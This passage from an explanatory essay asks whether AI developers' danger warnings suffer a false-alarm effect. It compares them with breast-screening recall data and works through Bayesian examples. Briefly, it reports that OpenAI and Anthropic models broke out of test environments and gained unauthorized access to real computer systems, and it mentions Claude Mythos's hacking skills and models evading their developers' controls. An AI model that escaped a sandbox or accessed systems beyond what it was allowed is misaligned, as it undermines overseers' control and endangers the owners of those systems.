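Commentators also expected false alarms during the COVID-19 pandemic to weaken the response. In *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?*, Skittrall, Fortune and colleagues (2020) calculated that when infections were as rare as in Britain in June 2020, testing 100,000 people without symptoms would find two infected people and wrongly identify about 50 others as infected. They warned that people who isolated unnecessarily might eventually stop responding, like the villagers in Aesop's fable. The prediction was reasonable, but they had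 no data to test it.

### Women who return after a false-positive mammogram

Breast screening provides the data that the pandemic cases lack. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, gives a false positive when it leads to further tests that find no cancer. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, report that 71% of the women whom the Dutch program sent to hospital in 2019 did not have cancer, which is close to the false alarm ratio of American tornado warnings. Unlike most households under a tornado warning, each woman learns whether her alarm was false, and clinics record whether she comes back.

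In *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024), Diana Miglioretti and colleagues analysed about 3.5 million screening mammograms from just over a million American women aged 40 to 73. They counted a woman as returning if she had another screening 9 to 30 months later, and adjusted for age, race, ethnicity and other differences. The table combines their results with each group's share of mammograms, taken from I.M. Matters' *False-positive mammograms linked with reduced uptake of future screening* (2024).

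| Result and recommended follow-up | Share of all mammograms | Women who returned | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormality found | 90.2% | 76.9% | – |
| False positive: more imaging at once | 5.8% | 75.0% | −1.9 (−3.1 to −0.7) |
| False positive: repeat in six months | 2.7% | 61.0% | −15.9 (−19.7 to −12.0) |
| False positive: biopsy | 1.3% | 66.9% | −10.0 (−14.2 to −5.9) |

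The average fall across all three kinds of false positive is about seven points, but the fall was eight times as large for women told to come back in six months as for those who only needed more images. Since all of these alarms were equally false, the burden of responding seems to matter more than the error itself. A woman who has another X-ray and learns she is well loses little, while one who waits six months may spend that time fearing cancer.

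Repeated false alarms had a further but fairly small effect. In *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti 2024), 56% of women returned after two consecutive mammograms that each led to a six-month repeat, compared with 61% after one such mammogram. That comparison may understate the effect of the second alarm, since women who came back after the first were probably more committed to screening.

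The American researchers could not see visits to clinics outside their network, so some women who seem to have stopped screening may still be having mammograms elsewhere. In the Dutch study, 81.2% of the 12,878 women who could have returned after a false positive went back to the screening program within three years, but 91.3% had either gone back or had follow-up in a hospital. Women who had needed a biopsy were less likely than the others to return to the program, but that difference disappeared when Voogd and colleagues included hospital follow-up. Doctors in the United States may also continue to monitor women outside routine screening after a biopsy or a six-month repeat, which could explain part of the fall in screening among these women.

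Earlier research had found the opposite for American women. *Systematic Review* (Brewer, Salz and Lillie, 2007) combined twelve studies of whether women returned for screening. In this table, a risk ratio above 1 means women were more likely to return after a false positive than after a normal result.

| Region | Studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1.07 (1.02 to 1.12) |
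| Europe | 5 | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) |
| Canada | 2 | 0.63 (0.50 to 0.80) |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that a false positive may make some women more anxious about cancer and therefore more careful about screening. They also cite a survey in which 98% of American adults who remembered a false positive from a cancer test were still glad they had been tested.

The conflict with the 2024 study may be partly because Brewer and colleagues tried to exclude women whose only follow-up was an earlier repeat mammogram. Those women are much like the group with the largest fall in the 2024 study, women told to return in six months. But even without that group, the average fall in the 2024 study is about three points, or a risk ratio of about 0.96. The 2024 study is the better guide to American women in recent years because it is far larger and uses clinic records throughout. The older results show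 that the same kind of false alarm can have different effects in different health systems.

How clinics handle a false alarm may explain some of these differences. Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues (2021), in *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result*, followed 4,847 women in Bologna, Italy, and found that 80.2% returned for screening. The return rate was 80.9% among women who had a final answer within five days of their follow-up tests, but 75.2% among those who waited longer. It was 73.2% at a hospital that recalled 17.8% of the women it screened, compared with 83.6% at one that recalled 4.6%. Women at the first hospital also waited longer for their follow-up tests, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from its frequent alarms.

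Women who have had a false-positive mammogram have more reason than most to return for screening. In *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, a study of 497,343 women in Sweden, 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others. A false positive is therefore evidence of a higher risk later, even though the woman did not have cancer at the time, and it does not mean she can safely skip her next mammogram.

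## How AI developers' danger claims came to be called false alarms

People who hear an AI developer's danger claim rarely learn whether it was a false alarm, because few of these claims say what should happen and by when. By contrast, a woman whose mammogram leads to a biopsy soon finds out. Critics have still called several developers' claims false alarms, sometimes within days, partly because the versions people heard were often more definite than what the developers had said.

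### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the possible misuses. About half of GPT-2's samples on familiar subjects were reasonable, but the program sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

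OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew some other researchers could reproduce the program, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the subject again in six months. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how likely harm was, by what date it would happen, or what result would show that the company had worried too much.

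Many news outlets gave a simpler account. The Next Web describes a slew of reports that day about an AI so dangerous that OpenAI couldn't release it. OpenAI's representatives later made two points that weren't in the headlines. They said they hadn't meant to suggest that they knew GPT-2 to be dangerous, only that they weren't completely sure it was safe, and that they were more worried about text generators in general than about this one.

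The Next Web puts some of the blame on OpenAI, which had emailed selected journalists in advance and mixed news of one program with a discussion of the ethics of releasing such programs. On 19 February the researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of, and accused OpenAI of deliberately blowing the story up. The same day Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Only five days had passed since the announcement, so these critics weren't reacting to a lack of harm after the warning. Others were more patient. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement, makes a case for releasing the model but takes no final position, and points out that even OpenAI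 didn't claim to be confident.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's position on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | People could use large models to deceive at scale |
| May | 345 million | Riskier than the smallest version, but much less so than the full one |
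| August | 774 million | Malicious use of this version could delay the full one |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI came closest to setting a test for its danger claim in August, when it wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not say how much misuse would be enough to change the plan.

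OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, its announcement of the full model, so the finding doesn't cover what people did with that model after its release. It still has some value as evidence, because other groups had released larger language models since August. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know about every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. A Cornell survey suggested that releasing the full model added little risk. People rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that had been public since August.

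Whether the GPT-2 warning was a false alarm depends on how one reads it. OpenAI's own search found little harm from GPT-2 itself, but the warning has held up better if it is read as being about text generators in general. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus lists mass disinformation among the harms that people have linked to ChatGPT, one of GPT-2's successors. The headlines were about GPT-2 alone, so people probably remember the narrower warning, which has held up less well.

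MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated GPT-2, thought withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop others from copying it. But Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group OpenAI belongs to, called the staged release a useful experiment because it had made researchers debate how to publish risky work.

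### Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking skills and announced a cybersecurity consortium that it partly funded.

A claim about what a model can already do doesn't need a date or a probability. Outsiders with access could test it by having the model look for flaws in a piece of software and asking the software's maintainers whether the flaws it reported were real. The claim that release would be dangerous is much harder to settle, because if a company withholds a model, nobody can see what criminals would have done with it. If no wave of attacks comes, Anthropic can credit its own restraint and the software repairs, and sceptics can say the danger was never serious. People had the same argument about the Year 2000 repairs.

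Marcus bet that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", though he had not been able to use it. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who accepted some of the results but had reasonable questions about the evidence: under what conditions had the model found the flaws, and how much had people helped? The friend also questioned Anthropic's motives, suspecting it of planting "seeds in the hype garden". Marcus still praised Anthropic for not releasing a potentially dangerous technology.

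One of his readers asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2. The comparison has some basis, because the two warnings came partly from the same people. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of seven people credited on OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the sincerity of AI developers' warnings, but he describes Amodei at OpenAI as constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. Someone who warns so readily will raise many false alarms without being dishonest, and listeners should allow for that.

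But the harmless release of GPT-2 is little evidence of what Mythos could do. The technology had changed a great deal in seven years, much more than the people warning about it. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies. The two warnings were also about different skills. Critics of the GPT-2 warning could reasonably doubt that fluent text would do much damage, since people already wrote plenty of propaganda, but a program that reliably breaks into computers can do damage without persuading anyone.

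Later events have made the claim about hacking skill easier to believe. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents show that current models can break into real systems, but they don't show how much harm a general release of Mythos would have done. The best evidence of that harm would come from an equally skilled model released without restrictions.

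### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

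Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

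That weekend, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. On Monday, 14 September, President Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared them to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed.

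In October, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) published another attack, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull The Plug. The table shows some of the September statements alongside later versions.

| Original statement | Later version |
|---|---|
| Coxon: the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" | Jones: Coxon quit over fears that AI "will wipe out humanity" |
| Hubinger: the chance is above 10% | Jones: the chance is 10% |
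| Hubinger: Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to have a plan | Stanciuc: Anthropic is "not on a path to finding one" |
| Coxon and Hubinger: AI could kill everyone | Trump: the hoax is that AI "is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World" |

Trump was probably answering many people at once, and none of these changes is unusual in journalism or politics. But replacing "could" with "will" makes the warning easier to disprove. If AI has killed nobody by 2036, Hubinger's estimate will look only slightly worse, while a prediction of certain doom will have failed. A listener who heard the confident version will then lose far more confidence in the warning than Hubinger's own words would justify.

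Hubinger gave both a date and a probability, which is rare among danger claims. Coxon gave a date but no probability in the statement that Serazio quotes. Amodei's call to slow down is a recommendation, so it can't turn out to be true or false, although the beliefs behind it can.

Hubinger's estimate is hard to check, even with a date and a probability, because it concerns a single event. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record that the warning was correct, so the record of extinction warnings can contain only false alarms and unresolved warnings, however well founded they are. Audiences would have to judge these warnings by smaller events that the same reasoning predicts, such as models evading their developers' controls.

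### The charge that the harm never came

Critics make two charges against AI developers, often in the same paragraph. The first is that the harm developers warned of has not happened. Jones recalls warnings of mass job losses, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass". Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes these people less reliable.

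Most of the earlier AI warnings that critics cite set no deadline, so a forecaster could not count them as false alarms. For the claim that terrible risks were imminent, Jones links to a report on a May 2023 statement. In it, industry leaders and researchers called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but they gave no date. Serazio's main example is a March 2023 open letter that called for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI systems but did not predict a catastrophe by any particular year.

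A demand for immediate action can imply a deadline, though. The letter's signatories wanted an immediate moratorium, the companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Someone who took the letter to mean that the next few models could be disastrous has learned something from the years since. How much they have learned depends on how likely they thought the signatories considered a disaster to be, because under the cost-loss rule people can ask for a precaution without predicting disaster if it isn't taken.

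A short period without extinction is very weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year and less than 0.1% in the first month. Jones published his essay a month after Hubinger's post. By then, a listener who began evenly divided between Hubinger's estimate and no danger at all should have lowered their belief in the estimate from 50% to 49.98%. After ten years without extinction, it should fall to 47%, the same as after one false alarm from the 10% source in the earlier example. If the risk grows as models improve, the first month is even weaker evidence.

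Jones's claim that these harms have not come to pass is most doubtful for loss of control. The summer's break-ins, which both companies had announced before he wrote, were small losses of control. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) treats them partly as evidence that the companies had designed unsafe experiments. That may be right, but it offers little reassurance about the companies' control of their models. The incidents were still far less severe than extinction, and someone can accept that they were serious without believing Hubinger's estimate.

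Jones also counts forecasts that had nothing to do with danger. He recalls that Bill Gates expected an end to spam by 2006, that Mark Zuckerberg promised life in the Metaverse, and that Musk expected people on Mars within ten years. These are good reasons to distrust technology executives' timetables, but they are errors of optimism, mostly by people other than those warning about AI. They show at most that Silicon Valley expects everything to happen too soon. A listener who applied that lesson to AI would still expect danger, but later than the people giving the warnings do.

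Trump treats an even broader group of people as a single source. In Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he answers the September warnings by attributing an earlier prediction, "We'll all be dead", to "the same people". A forecasting agency has one name and one record, so residents know whose false alarms they are counting. AI warnings come from rival companies, their former employees, academics and campaigners. A critic can therefore always find someone among them who has been wrong, to which a defender can always reply that it was someone else.

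### The charge that developers profit from fear

The other charge concerns motive, as it did for the World Health Organization in 2009. Serazio argues that extinction warnings help to sell AI, because a technology that can wipe out civilization should also be able to handle routine work such as email. He accepts that the risks can be real, but writes that the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale can be real too, and that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

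Other critics suggest different motives. Dave Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jones suspects that companies want regulations that would raise their rivals' costs. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated.

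A motive to warn makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If an honest company would warn 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise her estimate to 47%. If a company that wants to attract investors would warn 80% of the time in either case, its warning should leave her estimate at 10%. If she can't tell which kind of company issued the warning and thinks each equally likely, her estimate should rise to about 16%. The warning gives her no reason to go below 10% in any of these cases, so someone who becomes less worried about AI because the companies profit from worry is making a mistake.

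Evidence that a company has misled people is more damaging than evidence that it had a reason to. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's description of the model's training and failures. The card includes an alarming story about the model's behaviour but leaves out the testers' prompts and interventions. Authors such as Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story to large audiences, which the magazine calls "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made the model seem more independent than it was, and readers had no way to correct for it.

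Alexander rejects the profit explanations. He argues first that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, so running an AI company doesn't always lead people to warn about AI.

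The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry. It is weaker support for Hubinger's number than it looks, because the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the wording Alexander quotes has no ten-year limit. Alexander also claims that company staff are no more likely to give warnings than outsiders or former staff. To show that, he would need to compare how often people in each group give them, but he mainly lists well-known individuals.

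Some of those people gave up a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. The sales-pitch theory fits these people badly, since they no longer gain from the companies' success. As in the evacuation game, someone who gives up a lot to issue a warning is more credible than someone who gives up nothing, but can still be mistaken.

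Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. At least some of the industry's leaders therefore believed in the danger before they had an industry to promote. This is hard to reconcile with a second essay by Ball (2026), *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, whose subtitle calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

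But long-held beliefs don't rule out a commercial benefit. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and Fortune reports that the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded developer. Its warnings can be sincere and also support the reputation that attracts its customers, staff and investors. Early statements also can't explain why a company speaks when it does. Alexander's argument works well against people who think the fear is fake, but much less well against Serazio's view that sincere fear sells.

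In the same Associated Press story, Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than a statement because it delays products that the company could sell. To judge how much better, outsiders would need to know how long the pause lasted and how much money it cost the company.

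### Whether the label has changed how people respond

Jones thinks this has already done harm. He writes that the public no longer knows what to believe, and that constant exaggeration dilutes warnings about risks he considers real, such as rogue AI systems attacking critical infrastructure. This is the false-alarm hypothesis applied to AI, but he offers no measurements of trust before and after any warning. In the one poll he cites, 89% of the public supported regulating AI. If anything, that is evidence against his claim, but it is weak evidence, because a single figure can't show a trend and people may want regulation because they distrust the companies.

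Researchers could test the hypothesis by questioning the same people before and after a prominent warning passed without incident, as Bangerter and colleagues happened to do with the 2009 pandemic. They would also need to separate the effect of the warning from everything else that changes opinions of AI, including new products, job losses and real accidents. That would be difficult, because the warnings of September 2026 came only weeks after the companies announced the break-ins.

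To isolate the effect more cleanly, researchers could give everyone the same new warning about an AI model after telling a randomly chosen half about GPT-2. They could also vary whether the warning came from a company, a former employee or an academic, to see how much of any lost belief was due to the profit motive and how much to the record of past warnings. They should ask separately whether people believe the warning and whether they support the precaution it calls for. Some participants should read the headline version of the GPT-2 story and others what OpenAI wrote, to see how much of any lost belief was due to the retelling.

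The public response to the September warnings is a poor substitute for such tests. A hundred million people saw Coxon's posts, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. People were clearly still paying attention. But nobody knows how they would have responded if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019 without comment, so the size of the response can't show whether earlier warnings had reduced it.

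Trump comes closest to a documented case of a false-alarm effect in a person with the power to act, because he mentioned an earlier warning when he rejected the new ones. But people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, and he had others. He has said that talk of the risks is a hoax designed to help China, and according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. ABC News also notes that AI has been a major driver of recent American economic growth. In terms of the cost-loss rule, he may simply think that precautions cost too much, in which case it would have made little difference if every earlier warning had been right.

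His posts don't fully reflect what his government does. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some of the companies' models, and on 29 September he met AI executives at the White House. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

Several critics who distrust the companies want stricter control of AI, which suggests that lost credibility doesn't simply make people ignore the danger. Marcus doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos and treated that doubt as a reason for government oversight and an international treaty, since the public can't tell justified panic from advertising. Jones wants regulation based on information that people can verify. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks the industry shouldn't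 police itself. In South Carolina, most residents evacuated for Hurricane Floyd, though few named the governor's order as their main reason. People who doubt an AI company may likewise support precautions for their own reasons, though perhaps not the precautions the company asked for.

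## Which findings carry over to AI warnings

The warnings studied in hazard research differ from AI developers' danger claims in many ways. Some differences should make false alarms weaken later AI warnings more, and others less. The table compares six features. "Larger" means the false-alarm effect would probably be larger for AI than in the hazard studies, most of which found a modest effect or none.

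| Feature | Hazard finding | Does it carry over? | Likely change in the effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often warnings come, and how soon events settle them | In games with many quickly settled warnings, false alarms slightly weaken the response | Poorly, since well-known danger claims are few and most have no deadline | Unclear: fewer obvious failures, but also fewer successes to repair trust | Low |
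| Whether the hazard grows | People often take a harmless near miss as a sign of safety | Probably | Similar in size, but a worse mistake when each model is more capable | Moderate about what people should do, low about what they will do |
| Whether the warner makes the hazard and gains from attention | Trust in WHO and vaccine makers fell after the mild 2009 pandemic | Yes, and developers' motives are easier to see | Larger for belief, uncertain for action | Moderate for belief, low for action |
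| Whether others can confirm the warning | Coastal residents could follow the storm on television | No, since the public can't inspect a model | Larger for action | Moderate |
| Who must act, and at what cost | False alarms put women off breast screening most when the follow-up was burdensome | Partly | Smaller for cheap repairs, larger for costly laws | Moderate for software maintainers, low for legislators |
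| Whether anyone tells the audience what happened | Residents judge tornado warnings partly by how far they trust forecasters | Yes | Depends more on prior opinion than on the record | Moderate |

### Few warnings and almost no verdicts

Counties in the southeastern tornado surveys averaged about two and a half warnings a year, and each warning proved right or wrong within an hour or so. AI developers have made only a handful of danger claims that most people have heard of, and few of those included a date by which the danger would appear. Players in the road-salting and seasonal-forecast games saw a series of warnings and their outcomes in one sitting, so the games are a poor guide to the size of any false-alarm effect for AI.

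Research on people who never learn the outcome is a better guide to AI warnings. Residents' trust in forecasters predicted how common they thought false alarms were, while the official false-alarm ratio hardly did. If AI audiences behave the same way, people who already distrust technology companies will remember more false alarms than people who don't. A survey would then find that people who accuse developers of raising false alarms also dismiss new warnings, even if no false alarm had changed anyone's mind.

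A developer also has few chances to regain trust if nobody learns whether its warnings were right. In the flood model, trust recovers only after a correct warning, and a developer that warns only of human extinction can never benefit from one. Reporting software flaws gives a developer more chances to regain trust, because maintainers may confirm the flaws within days. We don't know whether a good record on flaws would make people take the same company's extinction warnings more seriously, but reputation can probably carry over between subjects. Swiss disappointment over swine flu seems to have affected how people rated the handling of bird flu.

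### A shepherd who breeds wolves

Trust in WHO fell after the 2009 influenza pandemic, even though WHO had not created the virus and critics could accuse it only of relying on advisers influenced by vaccine makers. AI developers build the systems they warn about and may attract customers and investors by warning, so a false alarm will probably damage their credibility more than it damaged WHO's.

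Unlike a forecaster, an AI developer can stop making the hazard it warns about, and people might ask why it doesn't. It could answer that its competitors are building the same technology with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but the public would find it hard to check. When a company releases a new model after a grave warning, listeners may conclude that it never believed the warning, which would be a reason to worry less, or that it did and decided to take the risk, which would not.

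People can stop believing AI developers without becoming less likely to act. South Carolina residents could follow the storm on television, but the public can't watch the danger from an AI model develop in the same way. People who stop believing developers have to rely on someone else's account, so confirmation by outsiders matters more for AI than it did for hurricanes.

### Who has to act

A developer that warns about a model's hacking skill is asking software maintainers to find and repair flaws. Each reported flaw is a small warning that a maintainer can check fairly quickly, so the findings from machine-alarm experiments carry over best to these reports. Maintainers who receive many bogus reports will probably answer later ones more slowly, as machine operators do after false alarms.

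*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an opinion essay, describes how more than 250 security professionals worked out within days what companies should do about Mythos, although the concerns rested on Anthropic's internal studies. By the cost-loss rule, this response made sense even for people who doubted Anthropic's claim, because a few days' work is a small burden compared with the harm from a wave of successful attacks.

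Legislators have much more to lose if they restrict a profitable industry. A legislature that passed an expensive law after an apparent false alarm might, by analogy with breast screening, hesitate more the next time than one that had only held a hearing. But legislators also answer to voters, parties and lobbyists, and they have staff who can look up what a warner actually said. The hazard studies mostly observed households, patients and students, so we can infer little from them about how a few hundred politicians will behave.

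Some precautions don't depend on anyone else's response. OpenAI could withhold GPT-2, and Anthropic could withhold Mythos, whether or not the public believed their warnings. A false alarm can't directly weaken these precautions, though ridicule might make a company less willing to withhold its next model.

### When each model is more capable than the last

Tornadoes change little from year to year, so a false alarm is mainly evidence about the forecaster's reliability. AI models change quickly, and people who defend repeated warnings argue that the harmlessness of earlier models, such as GPT-2, is weak evidence about a more capable new one, such as Mythos.

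A quiet period can also be due to luck. Ardid and colleagues studied Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields, which had only two minor eruptions in 14 years, neither of which hurt anyone. Over those years, acting on a forecasting program's alarms would have cost more than doing nothing. The researchers attribute the lack of casualties to favourable timing and the small number of people exposed. Allowing for worse luck, they estimate that precautions would cut expected losses by more than 40%. With AI, the danger may also be growing during a quiet period, because the models are improving and more companies depend on them.

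Critics can reply that this argument works equally well after every uneventful release. Someone who warned that the third model might be catastrophic, then said the same of the fourth and fifth, has never had to admit an error. The models differ, but if all three warnings relied on the same reasoning, the lack of a catastrophe each time is evidence against that reasoning. The public may also have paid for precautions each time.

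Both sides can be right. Suppose that, according to a theory, one of the next ten models will be the first capable of catastrophe, each is equally likely to be that model, and the danger will be obvious when that model is released. A listener gives the theory a 50% chance of being true and expects all ten models to be harmless if it is false.

| Harmless models so far | Belief in the theory | Chance that the next model is the dangerous one |
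|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Each harmless model makes it less likely that the theory that one of ten models will be dangerous is true, but it also leaves fewer models that could be the dangerous one. After nine harmless models, the theory has mostly failed, as a critic would say, but the warner is still right that the tenth model calls for more caution than the first did. If the tenth is also harmless, the theory is refuted. A warner who then says the danger lies in the next ten models has proposed a new theory, and listeners should give it a starting probability well below 50% because the last one failed.

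The listener in this example can judge the theory only because it specifies the last model that could prove it right. Real developers can't know how many models away a danger is, but they can say which skills a model would need before it could do the harm. Outsiders can then test for those skills without waiting for a catastrophe. If the skills appear and the predicted smaller harms don't follow, the developer who gave the warning should lower its estimate of the danger instead of predicting the same danger from a later model.

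Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold gave the two organisations something specific to disagree about months before anyone could know whether the larger danger was real.

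Such a test can use a measure that is less accurate than the best one. Ardid and colleagues found that a simple measure of how strongly the ground was shaking would have saved $187 million at Whakaari over about a decade, compared with $300 million for the best machine-learning program. The simple measure is less accurate, but officials can explain it to the public and audit it. AI developers could publish a crude measure that outsiders can follow, while still basing their own judgment on more detailed private evidence.

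### One warning worded two ways

Suppose a developer releases a model that is good at attacking industrial control systems and says, "This model may be catastrophic." Two years pass without anything most people would call a catastrophe. A listener's conclusion should depend on what she thought the developer meant. In this table, she starts out 50% sure that the warning is well founded and expects no catastrophe if it isn't.

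| What the listener took the warning to mean | Her belief in it after two quiet years |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is 80% likely within two years | 17% |
| Catastrophe is 5% likely within two years | 49% |
| Catastrophe is 5% likely within 20 years, with the risk spread evenly | 49.9% |
| Catastrophe is possible at some time | 50% |

If she thinks the developer is equally likely to have intended any of the first three meanings, her belief should fall to about 42%. Critics can hold the developer to the first meaning, while the developer can claim afterwards that it meant the last. People may also disagree about whether the two years were quiet. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital for a week, some would call it the predicted catastrophe and others an ordinary crime.

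The developer could instead have said: "There is a 5% chance that within two years attackers using this model will cut off electricity to at least 100,000 homes for a full day. The national energy regulator will have access to our records and decide whether this has happened." This harm is serious, though much smaller than extinction, and people would still be alive to check whether it had occurred.

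A listener who began 50% confident that the warning was founded should be 49% confident after two quiet years. If the regulator instead confirmed such an attack, that confidence should rise a great deal, for example to 83% if the attack had only a 1% chance of happening when the warning was unfounded. An honest developer who names a harm and a date therefore loses almost no credibility with a careful listener and can gain a lot.

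With less careful listeners, the precise warning could harm the developer more than the vague one. By a forecaster's definition, it becomes a false alarm if the two years pass without a catastrophe, which will happen 19 times out of 20 if the 5% is accurate. Critics could cite each of those false alarms, whereas "may be catastrophic" never becomes one by that definition. Developers who fear embarrassment therefore have a reason to stay vague.

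The developer should also say whether the 5% estimate assumes that power companies will repair their systems. If it assumes no repairs, and the companies then make them, two years without an incident is even weaker evidence against the estimate.

A single warning of a 5% chance of harm hardly tests the warner. It would take 43 independent warnings of this kind, with no harm following any of them, to lower belief in the warner from 50% to about 10%. No company is likely to issue that many, but someone could collect dated warnings from developers, academics and former employees and publish a score for each group. Many of those warnings would concern the same AI skills and would tend to prove right or wrong together, so 43 warnings might amount to only a few independent tests.

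### Probabilities, follow-ups and costs

Stated probabilities have the best experimental support of these remedies. People given probabilities made better decisions in both the road-salting task and the 100-round game, and in the game wrong forecasts reduced later compliance less. But those experiments used fairly high probabilities. Forecasters could also base the chance of freezing on years of weather records, whereas Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment. An audience that distrusts Anthropic has no particular reason to trust a number from one of its staff.

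The evidence for published follow-ups is weaker. OpenAI followed up on its GPT-2 warning twice in 2019, but people still remember the original headlines. In Bologna, women who got a final result soon after a false-positive mammogram were more likely to return for screening, though other differences between the women could explain this.

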